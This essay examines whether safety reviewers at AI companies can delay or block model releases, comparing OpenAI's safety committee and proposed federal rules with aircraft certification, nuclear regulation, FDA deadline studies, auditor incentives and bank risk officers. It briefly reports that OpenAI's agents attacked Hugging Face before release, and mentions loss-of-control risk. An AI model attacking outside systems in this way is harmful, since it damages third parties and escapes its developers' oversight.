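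The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms that it can do so even when the company's risk thresholds would permit the release. So the committee could hold the model with the hospital flaw even if leadership correctly argued that the flaw fell below the "High" threshold. This authority adds a check missing from the Preparedness Framework, which gives leadership the final decision and doesn't reflect the agreement.

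OpenAI (2025) had already said in February that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The agreements made this power harder to take away. OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before making any material change to it, California's agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and disputes go to a San Francisco court.

California's agreement also provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Depending on the contract's wording, a launch might have to wait for the committee's approval, or it might go ahead unless the committee orders a halt in time. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions it covers.

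There is some evidence that the committee uses its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed releases on many other occasions. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. This is better evidence of the committee's power in practice than a written rule, and it suggests that the public accounts of OpenAI's pauses leave out some successful objections. But Kolter didn't identify the models or the reasons. If leadership readily accepted every request, the committee's power hasn't been tested against a chief executive determined to launch.

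A tester needs a way to reach the committee, but neither agreement gives staff the right to contact it. The chair receives the information that the company's directors regularly get, plus any additional safety information they are given, so a finding that leadership withholds from those directors may not reach the chair either. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it has its own staff. Its members would find it hard to check a disputed test result within a working week.

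Most directors sit on both the nonprofit's board and the company's. When the deal was announced, CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not answered the news outlet's questions about how the nonprofit would stay independent. The agreements required at least one nonprofit director besides Kolter to be off the company's board by late October 2026. Paul Christiano's appointment in September appears to meet that requirement, since Christiano has no vote on the company's board.

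Enforcement depends on how much attention two elected officials and their staff give to one company. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) also joined a multistate letter to OpenAI on August 4 about the Hugging Face attack. But a tester can't go to court to enforce the agreements, which don't bind any other developer.

### Proposals in Washington

The US government's review of models before release has been voluntary. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a federal body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test major models before and after launch. The agreements did not give the center power to block a model's release.

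In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued in June 2026 that this was no longer enough. He compared advanced AI models to aircraft, cars and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated, and proposed regulation patterned on the FAA's. A qualified outside body would test every model above a computing threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could then block a model if those risks were unacceptable. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

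Anthropic had previously supported laws that mainly required transparency. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have produced paperwork while missing the real risks. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, but wants safeguards against political favouritism in their use. His proposals include no rights for reviewers inside companies, and they leave open whether a developer could launch before an outside test was finished, which determines who benefits from delay.

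A narrower law might let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would reverse the burden of proof that makes aviation law effective, under which an aircraft can't fly until its maker shows that the design complies. At Davis-Besse, the NRC similarly believed it needed proof of a leak before it could invoke its leak rule. A court hearing would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but the evidence would come largely from the company's own testers, whom executives might have just overruled.

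Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress.

### What carries over from aircraft and reactors

AI testers, unlike Boeing's delegated reviewers, rarely have an agreed standard to cite, which is the most serious weakness in the comparison. Without a standard, a legal veto would be easy to challenge in court and to misuse, since a reviewer could block a model out of general unease.

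Companies can partly fill the gap by setting their own standards in advance. The European code requires measurable risk levels, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes an example for cyberattacks. A model would reach one level if it could solve, half the time, hacking problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. A reviewer can check that without first getting others to agree on what "dangerous" means. But METR doesn't claim that its template, which draws mainly on the European code, would reduce risks to an acceptable level. Meeting a threshold that a company wrote for itself also isn't comparable to meeting an aviation regulation based on decades of crashes.

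Standards also tend not to cover the cases that cause the fiercest disputes. Thiokol's engineers had no agreed temperature limit for the shuttle's joints, and the NRC's rule on leaks didn't settle what to do about a leak that nobody could see. The outcome of both disputes depended heavily on what would happen by default while people were still unsure. An AI company faces the same choice of default whenever a test is unfinished, so that lesson applies to AI even though the technical standards don't.

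Aviation remains a useful comparison even though AI models are released much faster than new airliners are certified. Type certification, the approval of a new aircraft design, often takes five years or more, while OpenAI went from its first warning about Astra's hacking ability to clearing the model for release in under four weeks. A review as slow as type certification would still be running after the AI model had gone out of use. Airworthiness certificates, which each aircraft needs before it can carry passengers, are a better guide. Boeing delivers several hundred aircraft a year, and reviewers approve or refuse each one within a production schedule measured in days. They can work this quickly because other people have already set the standards and examined the design. An AI company could similarly agree on its tests in advance and rehearse them on earlier snapshots, leaving a short list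 of checks for the final version.

Certification works badly when a product changes often. Boeing's late expansion of MCAS left the FAA's training staff relying on an outdated description. AI developers change models much more often, sometimes by altering only the instructions or the tools a model can use. The European code addresses this by requiring an updated assessment before a company releases a deliberate change that undermines its earlier safety case, but somebody still has to notice that the change is big enough to require one.

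Boeing can't legally deliver an aircraft that a reviewer refuses to approve, but an AI company needs no licence and can still release a model when a tester refuses. Experience in aviation may therefore suggest that reviewers at AI companies can achieve more today than they actually can. A legislature could remove this difference by requiring a licence, so it is no argument against giving AI reviewers similar backing. The stronger objection is still that a regulator may know too little to settle disputes between a company and its reviewers.

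Approval before release would also come too late for some of the dangers. An unfinished airliner threatens few people outside its hangar, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released all the models involved. Nuclear law fits this problem better because an owner needs permission to build a reactor and again to operate it. Amodei accepts that the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that they might then need stricter rules than his. SB 53 does not require large developers to get permission for internal use, but they must cover the risks of that use in the framework they publish and follow, and send the state a confidential summary of their risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

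## Surveys and interviews with reviewers and engineers

Often only reviewers know how common it is for managers to pressure them, even where the law forbids it. Boeing surveyed its delegated reviewers in November 2016, while it was seeking certification for the 737 MAX, and more than 520 answered. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure. Of these, 80% had perceived it in more than one situation, or about 31% of all respondents.

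According to a letter from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2019), 29% of the reviewers were also concerned about what would happen if they reported undue pressure. Official complaints would therefore probably understate the problem. In written comments, reviewers blamed heavy workloads, schedule pressure and their dual role as Boeing's technical experts and the FAA's representatives.

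When Congress asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the survey in 2019, he pointed out that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. That doesn't contradict the other figures, because a reviewer can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to do it.

The survey covered staff working on a range of airliners, as Bloomberg noted, so the 39% figure is not specific to the 737 MAX. Boeing asked about perceived pressure, and a reviewer who felt pressured may still have refused to sign. The result also depends on who chose to answer. Suppose managers have pressured 20 of a company's 100 reviewers. If 60% of those 20 answer the survey but only 30% of the others do, the pressured share among respondents will be 33%. If fear keeps all but 15% of the 20 from answering, the share will be 11%.

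In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA also sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on delegated reviewers, according to Claims Journal.

The House committee also heard from Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737 MAX. He was not a delegated reviewer and could only advise. In June 2018 he emailed the head of the 737 programme to warn that exhausted employees under schedule pressure were getting around established processes, and he recommended pausing the production line. It took him more than five weeks to get a meeting. Pierson testified that when he said the military would stop in such a situation, the programme head replied that the military was "not a profit-making organization".

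Pierson retired that August. After the first crash he wrote to Muilenburg and then to every member of the board. A company lawyer discussed his concerns with him, but he says the board never replied. Muilenburg testified that Boeing had added some quality checks in response to Pierson's warnings, but had not slowed production at the time. Pierson's account shows that a warning can reach the top of a company without changing the schedule. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash, so his account doesn't show that stopping the line would have saved anyone.

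### AI ethics staff who rely on persuasion

Early interview studies of AI companies mostly covered "responsible AI" staff, who work on problems such as unfair treatment of minorities, privacy and unexplained decisions. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed practitioners at major companies about which organisational structures helped or hindered them, and which they would prefer.

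*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how launches affect this work. The researchers interviewed 25 people for 30 to 70 minutes each and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. Most interviewees were current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without an ethics role.

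Most interviewees found product teams friendly, but conflict arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. One interviewee described the typical response as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch". Another said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of somebody's product. Interviewees wanted the authority to require changes before a launch. Because they lacked it, they looked for allies, learned which team members had influence, and talked about "a better product" instead of "ethics".

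Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when a major change would delay the launch, and this made the teams harder to persuade. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, before teams had much to lose by following their advice.

Ethics staff also had to prove their case in the company's own terms. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to find evidence that it would lose more by leaving a feature alone than by restricting it. He never saw evidence that strong, and the default was to proceed without it, as with the Challenger launch. Reorganisations gave the same intern three bosses in three months and broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on.

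One interviewee, who had started his company's ethics work, left because he expected that he would have to tell a team to cancel a launch and would have no protection if he did. Ali and colleagues conclude that individuals carry risks that the organisation should bear, and that the burden is heavier for people from marginalised backgrounds. They also interviewed a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He argued that a small team couldn't audit every product and that launches already had their own reviews. His point about the workload is reasonable, but academics had repeatedly criticised his company's algorithms for racial bias.

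Engineers outside ethics teams have described similar limits. *It's About Power* (Widder et al., 2023) reports ethical concerns from a survey of 115 software engineers and interviews with 21. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether an industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve them, partly because their own position was insecure and partly because of what their employers rewarded.

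### What changed by 2026

These studies describe companies as they were several years ago. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025, and found progress. In the early studies, one motivated employee often tested for unfairness without a formal process. Since 2023, researchers have more often found specialist jobs, established procedures and, in a few cases, performance targets that reward staff for documenting problems. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought companies had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

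The conflict with launch dates has lasted longer. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Staff in several studies, including one from 2025, had to fit their tests into product teams' timetables, and some had time only for superficial checks. Many papers also report that leaders push back when responsible-AI work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups seem to have more difficulty than large companies, because they are often struggling to survive and have no dedicated team.

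The figure of 120 counts each study once, whether it involved a dozen people or a thousand, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of practitioners have this problem. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies with an average of 27 participants, while only two studies ran controlled experiments. Just nine studies included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues have all published studies of this kind, and five of the nine researchers work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field well but are insiders.

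A researcher's questions can also encourage a particular answer. The interview guide for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, includes a prompt about how business pressures "such as speed to market" affect responsible development. A manager who hears that question is more likely to talk about speed than one who is asked what makes the job difficult.

Watching people at work avoids some of this. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers sat in on three governance meetings and eight project meetings at one technology organisation in 2023, as well as four working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist. They had planned to improve the organisation's checklists and audits, but found that practitioners' resistance to using them was a more pressing problem. The researchers warn against generalising from a single organisation,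 but their finding still matters for a veto, because a reviewer can't judge a model properly if the people who built it treat the review as irrelevant.

### From ethics teams to catastrophic-risk reviewers

Nearly all of this research concerns staff whose position differs from that of someone testing a frontier model for hacking ability.

| | Ethics staff in the interview studies | Catastrophic-risk reviewers at frontier developers |
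|---|---|---|
| Typical concern | Unfair, opaque or intrusive products | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Rule to cite in a dispute | Often a broad principle | A published framework with risk thresholds |
| Way to reach senior people | A sympathetic manager | An advisory group or a designated officer |
| Who else is watching | Customers, journalists and some regulators | Also outside assessors and, for OpenAI, two attorneys general |

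These differences probably give catastrophic-risk reviewers more influence. A tester who finds that a model has crossed a published threshold doesn't need to disguise the problem as a product-quality issue. But a higher-stakes finding can also cause a longer and more expensive delay, which gives executives more reason to dispute it. The interview studies are therefore more useful for identifying how authority can fail than for estimating how often it fails at OpenAI or Anthropic.

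### What is known about frontier company staff

No one seems to have published a survey of frontier safety reviewers on how often managers have overruled or hurried them. The closest attempt is an anonymous survey that the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit founded in Berlin, developed with Coventry University. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns staff might raise, what stops them, and how their companies handle concerns. No results appear to be public yet.

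Respondents to AIWI's survey don't have to name their employer, so the organisers include questions that only an insider should be able to answer and look for inconsistent responses. AIWI doesn't plan to compare companies. This may reassure employees who fear harming their employer, but the results won't show which companies give reviewers the most authority.

Companies can also discourage such research. When AIWI ran a campaign asking a company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels, the company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews for their earlier study. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who took part refused to be recorded. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier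 AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that outside reviewers may meet the same reluctance, because employees fear breaching confidentiality agreements or creating evidence for a lawsuit against the company.

For now, most evidence about staff at frontier AI companies comes from people who felt strongly enough to speak. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a government-commissioned report on workers' private worries. The report's co-author called the level of concern "difficult to overstate". AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. It also followed six whistleblowers who gave their names. One still works for the company where they raised concerns, and another won a legal case but can't find work.

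Evidence from other industries suggests these fears are reasonable. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that speaking out harmed the whistleblower's career in 43% to 57% of cases. However, a reviewer who objects in a meeting takes a much smaller risk than someone who goes to a regulator or the press.

Some staff at frontier AI companies now criticise their employers openly. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress-testing of alignment, publicly put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger kept the job, which is a small sign that Anthropic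 tolerates dissent, at least from a senior researcher. Coxon and Hubinger were giving opinions about the danger, and neither described a launch that went ahead over a reviewer's objection.

### What experts and employees want

Surveys of expert opinion measure agreement about good practice, which people can reach without having seen it work. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict unsafe uses and have testers attack their models.

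Leading developers have since adopted versions of most of these practices. The near-unanimous agreement on testing is not evidence that experts support a reviewer's veto, because an expert can favor testing before release and still want the chief executive to make the final decision.

In June 2024, current and former staff of frontier AI companies signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites in its discussion of whistleblower protection. All the signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. These demands would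 make it safer for staff to escalate concerns, but wouldn't give anyone the authority to stop a release.

Two years later, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) drew far more signatures, 1,171 from employees of frontier companies, perhaps partly because signing it was less risky. It criticised no employer and asked for government support rather than new rights for staff. Its signatories included senior figures such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so it can't be read as a protest by powerless staff.

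The statement describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Jared Kaplan, reportedly Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, also signed it, so even someone with formal authority over releases evidently saw a need for help from outside the company.

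## Measured effects of deadlines and of reviewer independence

Drug regulators approve dozens of new medicines a year and record much of what goes wrong with them afterwards. Researchers can therefore count the hurried approvals that ended well, a kind of case that accident inquiries leave out. Researchers have made similar comparisons for pollution auditors, banks and nuclear plants.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

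Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. Congress then let it charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. It had to finish 90% of reviews within six months for priority drugs, which improve significantly on existing treatments, and within 12 months for the rest. Congress cut the longer deadline to ten months in 1997. The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets.

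In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines later had more safety problems. The FDA checked the data and found mistakes. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five "black-box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, but replied that the FDA's records were also missing many. He published his raw data with a 151-page memo.

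KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later received a black-box warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The first version gave rates of 14% and 3%. The corrected rates represent only about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others, so a few missing warnings were enough to lower the ratio from nearly 5:1 to 3:1.

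In a larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues first tested whether the deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and 12 times as likely as in the eighth. Before the deadlines existed, the approval rate was lower in the sixth month than in either of those months, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused the sixth-month spike.

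The follow-up compared the later safety of 337 drugs. For those approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. The second figure is very imprecise, with a margin of error from about 1.5 to 32, because withdrawals are so rare.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they rushed this stage. A hurried reviewer may be right to approve a drug but leave out a warning about dosage. An AI company could similarly be right to release a model but set its usage limits badly.

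These results have another possible explanation. Reviewers finish easy cases early, so the difficult ones may be left until near the deadline and cause more problems whatever the reviewers do. The 2012 study matched similar drugs and adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience, but it could not adjust for doubts that only the reviewers knew about.

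### Short reviews and rushed reviews

Two later studies reached different conclusions. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs and biological treatments approved between 2001 and 2010 for a median of nearly 12 years. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, which included FDA safety announcements as well as black-box warnings and withdrawals.

Treatments that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events of treatments with longer reviews. Some reviews are probably short because the evidence is clear, so the number of days is a poor guide to whether anyone rushed, both in drug reviews and in AI testing.

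In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors*, FDA researchers Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) found that neither the timing of a drug's review nor the size of its clinical trials predicted later safety problems. They used an internal database of 219 drugs, of which 11 left the market for safety reasons and 30 received new black-box warnings. They suggest that reviewers could not have detected these problems from the data available, in which case more time would not have helped.

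One of these researchers, Clark Nardinelli, had written the FDA's 2008 reply to Carpenter. The agency has better records than outsiders, but it has a stake in the result. With at most 41 affected drugs, its study could easily have missed a moderate effect. A real link between deadlines and safety problems still seems more likely than not, though it is probably smaller than the first study reported.

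### Deadlines that nobody set

Reviewers also hurry when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2020) that drug regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.64% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals in the week before Lunar New Year. The FDA's financial year ends in September, so a budget target can't explain a rush in December.

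Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs. The figure is less certain for the United States, where it falls just short of statistical significance when the researchers compare drugs for the same disease in the same year. Reports of harm also depend on how many people take a drug, but adjusting for the size of the American market did not remove the pattern.

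Cohen and colleagues also tested whether companies timed applications for their worst drugs to reach regulators when they were distracted. They calculated when the FDA would have decided on each American drug if it had kept to its normal timetable. Drugs due in December were no more dangerous than others, so the extra harm was associated with approval in December, not with the application date. December drugs were also no more novel than others. The effect was larger in years when regulators approved an unusually high share of their drugs in December.

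The researchers estimate that rushed approvals cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. They can't say whether the rush does more harm than good, because they have no measure of how much patients benefited from getting drugs sooner. They suggest that regulators re-examine drugs approved just before a holiday or the end of the year before letting them onto the market. An AI company could likewise re-examine a model before release if its testers cleared it on the last working day before a conference.

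### An experiment on hurry

Psychologists can assign time pressure at random, which doesn't happen in drug approvals, although the tasks they set are usually far removed from safety review. In the best-known example, "From Jerusalem to Jericho" (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to another building to give a short talk and told some of them that they were late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in the greatest hurry. Students who were going to talk about the Good Samaritan were not significantly more likely to help than the others.

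The experiment had only 40 participants, and a student walking past a stranger is in a different position from an engineer contradicting a vice president. But it does suggest that hurry can change what people do without changing what they believe is right. It is hard to find experiments that vary a deadline and record whether professional reviewers object to a release. Researchers could run one fairly easily by giving experienced testers the same flawed model and evidence, telling half of them that the launch is tomorrow, and counting how many in each group refuse to approve it.

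### Who chooses and pays the auditor

More time won't help much if a reviewer has a financial reason to approve. The strongest evidence on this comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The rules barred auditors from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and doing one properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

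The trial covered 473 factories around two cities and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose about half the factories for a new system.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee | Negotiable, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, set in advance |
| Who checks the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeat a random 20% without warning |
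| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 52,500 for the rest |

Near the end of the trial, the researchers had the colleges take readings at some factories audited under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

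Across all pollutants, the new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more pollution at the factories in the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives, not from hiring more honest auditors. Too many readings still fell just below the limit under the new system, so the improvement wasn't complete.

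The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual variation in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the factories.

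The auditors could only report and had no veto, but factories changed what they did because the regulator was willing to act on the reports. This is good evidence that advisory authority can work if the adviser gains nothing from a favourable answer and somebody with power reads the advice. If the same auditors had held a veto under the old system, they would probably have sold their approval.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, a higher fee would do little without repeat measurements, because a factory could still bribe the auditor.

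Some of this would transfer to AI. METR and Transluce already work without payment from the companies they assess, but the companies still choose them. An industry fund could pay assessors, and a third party could assign them at random. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy. A second team could rerun a fifth of a company's automated tests on the same model version, but it couldn't check a tester's judgment the way a college checks a chimney smoke reading.

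### Banks whose risk officers had more standing

The bank studies are closer to the situation of a company's safety reviewer. A bank's risk officers can object to profitable loans and trades, and their influence depends partly on their rank. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at American bank holding companies. Its components include whether the chief risk officer is a senior executive, how that officer's pay compares with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee is.

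Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and performed better. They also had lower tail risk, the risk of rare but very large losses. From 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores in one year tended to have lower tail risk and higher profits relative to assets the next year.

But a cautious board may both promote its risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. The bank would then be safer because of its culture, and the risk officer's rank would only be a sign of that culture. Giving the same rank to a risk officer at a reckless bank might achieve nothing.

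An earlier version of the study, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any culture that stays the same. The researchers also allowed for the possibility that a bank's past risk influenced the strength of its controls, and the result held. They couldn't rule out the effect of a culture that changes. If a new chief executive arrives, promotes the risk officer and sells the riskiest mortgages in the same year, the promotion will look more effective than it was.

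A formal body may also have less effect than the people in it. In *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) found that setting up a board risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. In their theory, such a committee is valuable even if the bank takes as much risk as before. The committee finding is compatible with the index finding, because the index measures how much standing risk managers have, and a bank can set up a committee without giving them any. An AI company's announcement of a new safety committee is therefore weak evidence that its releases will be safer.

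### Nuclear plants with stronger profit motives

Sales of American nuclear plants offer a test of whether commercial pressure always weakens safety. After the electricity market changed, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. The utilities could usually recover their costs through the prices they charged customers. The new owners' income depended on the electricity they could sell, so they had more to gain from running the plants, and some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety.

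Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at reactors that were sold with changes at the others over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all reactors equally, such as a new federal rule. The sold reactors generated more electricity, and their safety improved on the measures she used.

The likely reason is that an idle reactor earns nothing. Supporters of the sales had argued that the new owners would work hard to avoid costly shutdowns (Hausman 2011, working paper). A failing pump can stop production as well as endanger the plant, so maintaining it helps both production and safety.

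The costs at Davis-Besse show how strong this incentive can be. After workers found the hole, the shutdown and repairs cost as much as 1,160 days of replacement power at the 2000 price. An owner who pays for both the inspection and any such shutdown should accept an extra day of inspection whenever it reduces the chance of the shutdown by more than one in 1,160. The owner of Davis-Besse still put off the inspection, because such an incentive works only if managers believe the danger is real.

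The incentive also works only for harm that falls on the owner. Hausman's data include many small failures but no meltdown, and most of the damage from a meltdown would fall on other people. Better results on ordinary incidents therefore don't prove that an owner is taking enough care to prevent a meltdown. The incentive may also weaken as a plant nears the end of its life and the owner has less future income to lose. Hausman (2014) noted in an article for the London School of Economics that American reactors were ageing and that some might struggle to stay profitable.

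An AI company's incentives resemble a reactor owner's only when an accident stops the company's work. OpenAI lost at least two weeks of training after the attack on Hugging Face, so it now has a commercial reason to prevent another. But if a customer uses a released model to attack a hospital, the company can keep selling it to everyone else. A rule that automatically suspended a model after a serious incident would make an AI company's incentives more like a reactor owner's. It would also give companies a reason to hide incidents, which is harder to do at a nuclear plant with a federal inspector on site.

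### Data that would settle the question for AI

No published study seems to relate how long AI companies tested their models to the problems that appeared afterwards. The reports of shortened testing concern a few releases, mostly at one company, and nobody has compared these releases with unhurried ones.

Such a study would need a record of every release that a company considered, including those it delayed or cancelled. For each one, researchers would need to know:

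- when testers first received the version that shipped
- how much testing the company planned and how much it did
- what the testers recommended and what the company decided
- how many people used the model, and for what
- which serious problems appeared within a fixed period, such as six months

Someone who doesn't know how long the testing took should judge which problems are serious. The dispute over black-box warnings shows how much a few classifications can matter. Usage figures are also needed, because a popular model will produce more complaints than an obscure one, just as a popular drug does.

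If hurried AI releases caused serious problems 15% of the time and other releases 5%, as in the corrected drug figures, a study would need about 140 releases of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No developer has that many major models, so several companies would have to pool their records and include smaller updates. The follow-up period would also be short. In the study by Downing and colleagues, problems took a median of 4.2 years to appear in the treatments that had them, and an AI model has usually gone out of use by that age.

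Even a large set of records could mislead, because companies probably test their most dangerous models longest, which might make long reviews appear to cause accidents. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying launches whose dates changed for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a rival's announcement. Companies could also run a trial on minor updates, giving a random half of them an extra week of testing and counting the problems testers find. The other half would go out on the usual schedule, so the trial would not increase the risk to users.
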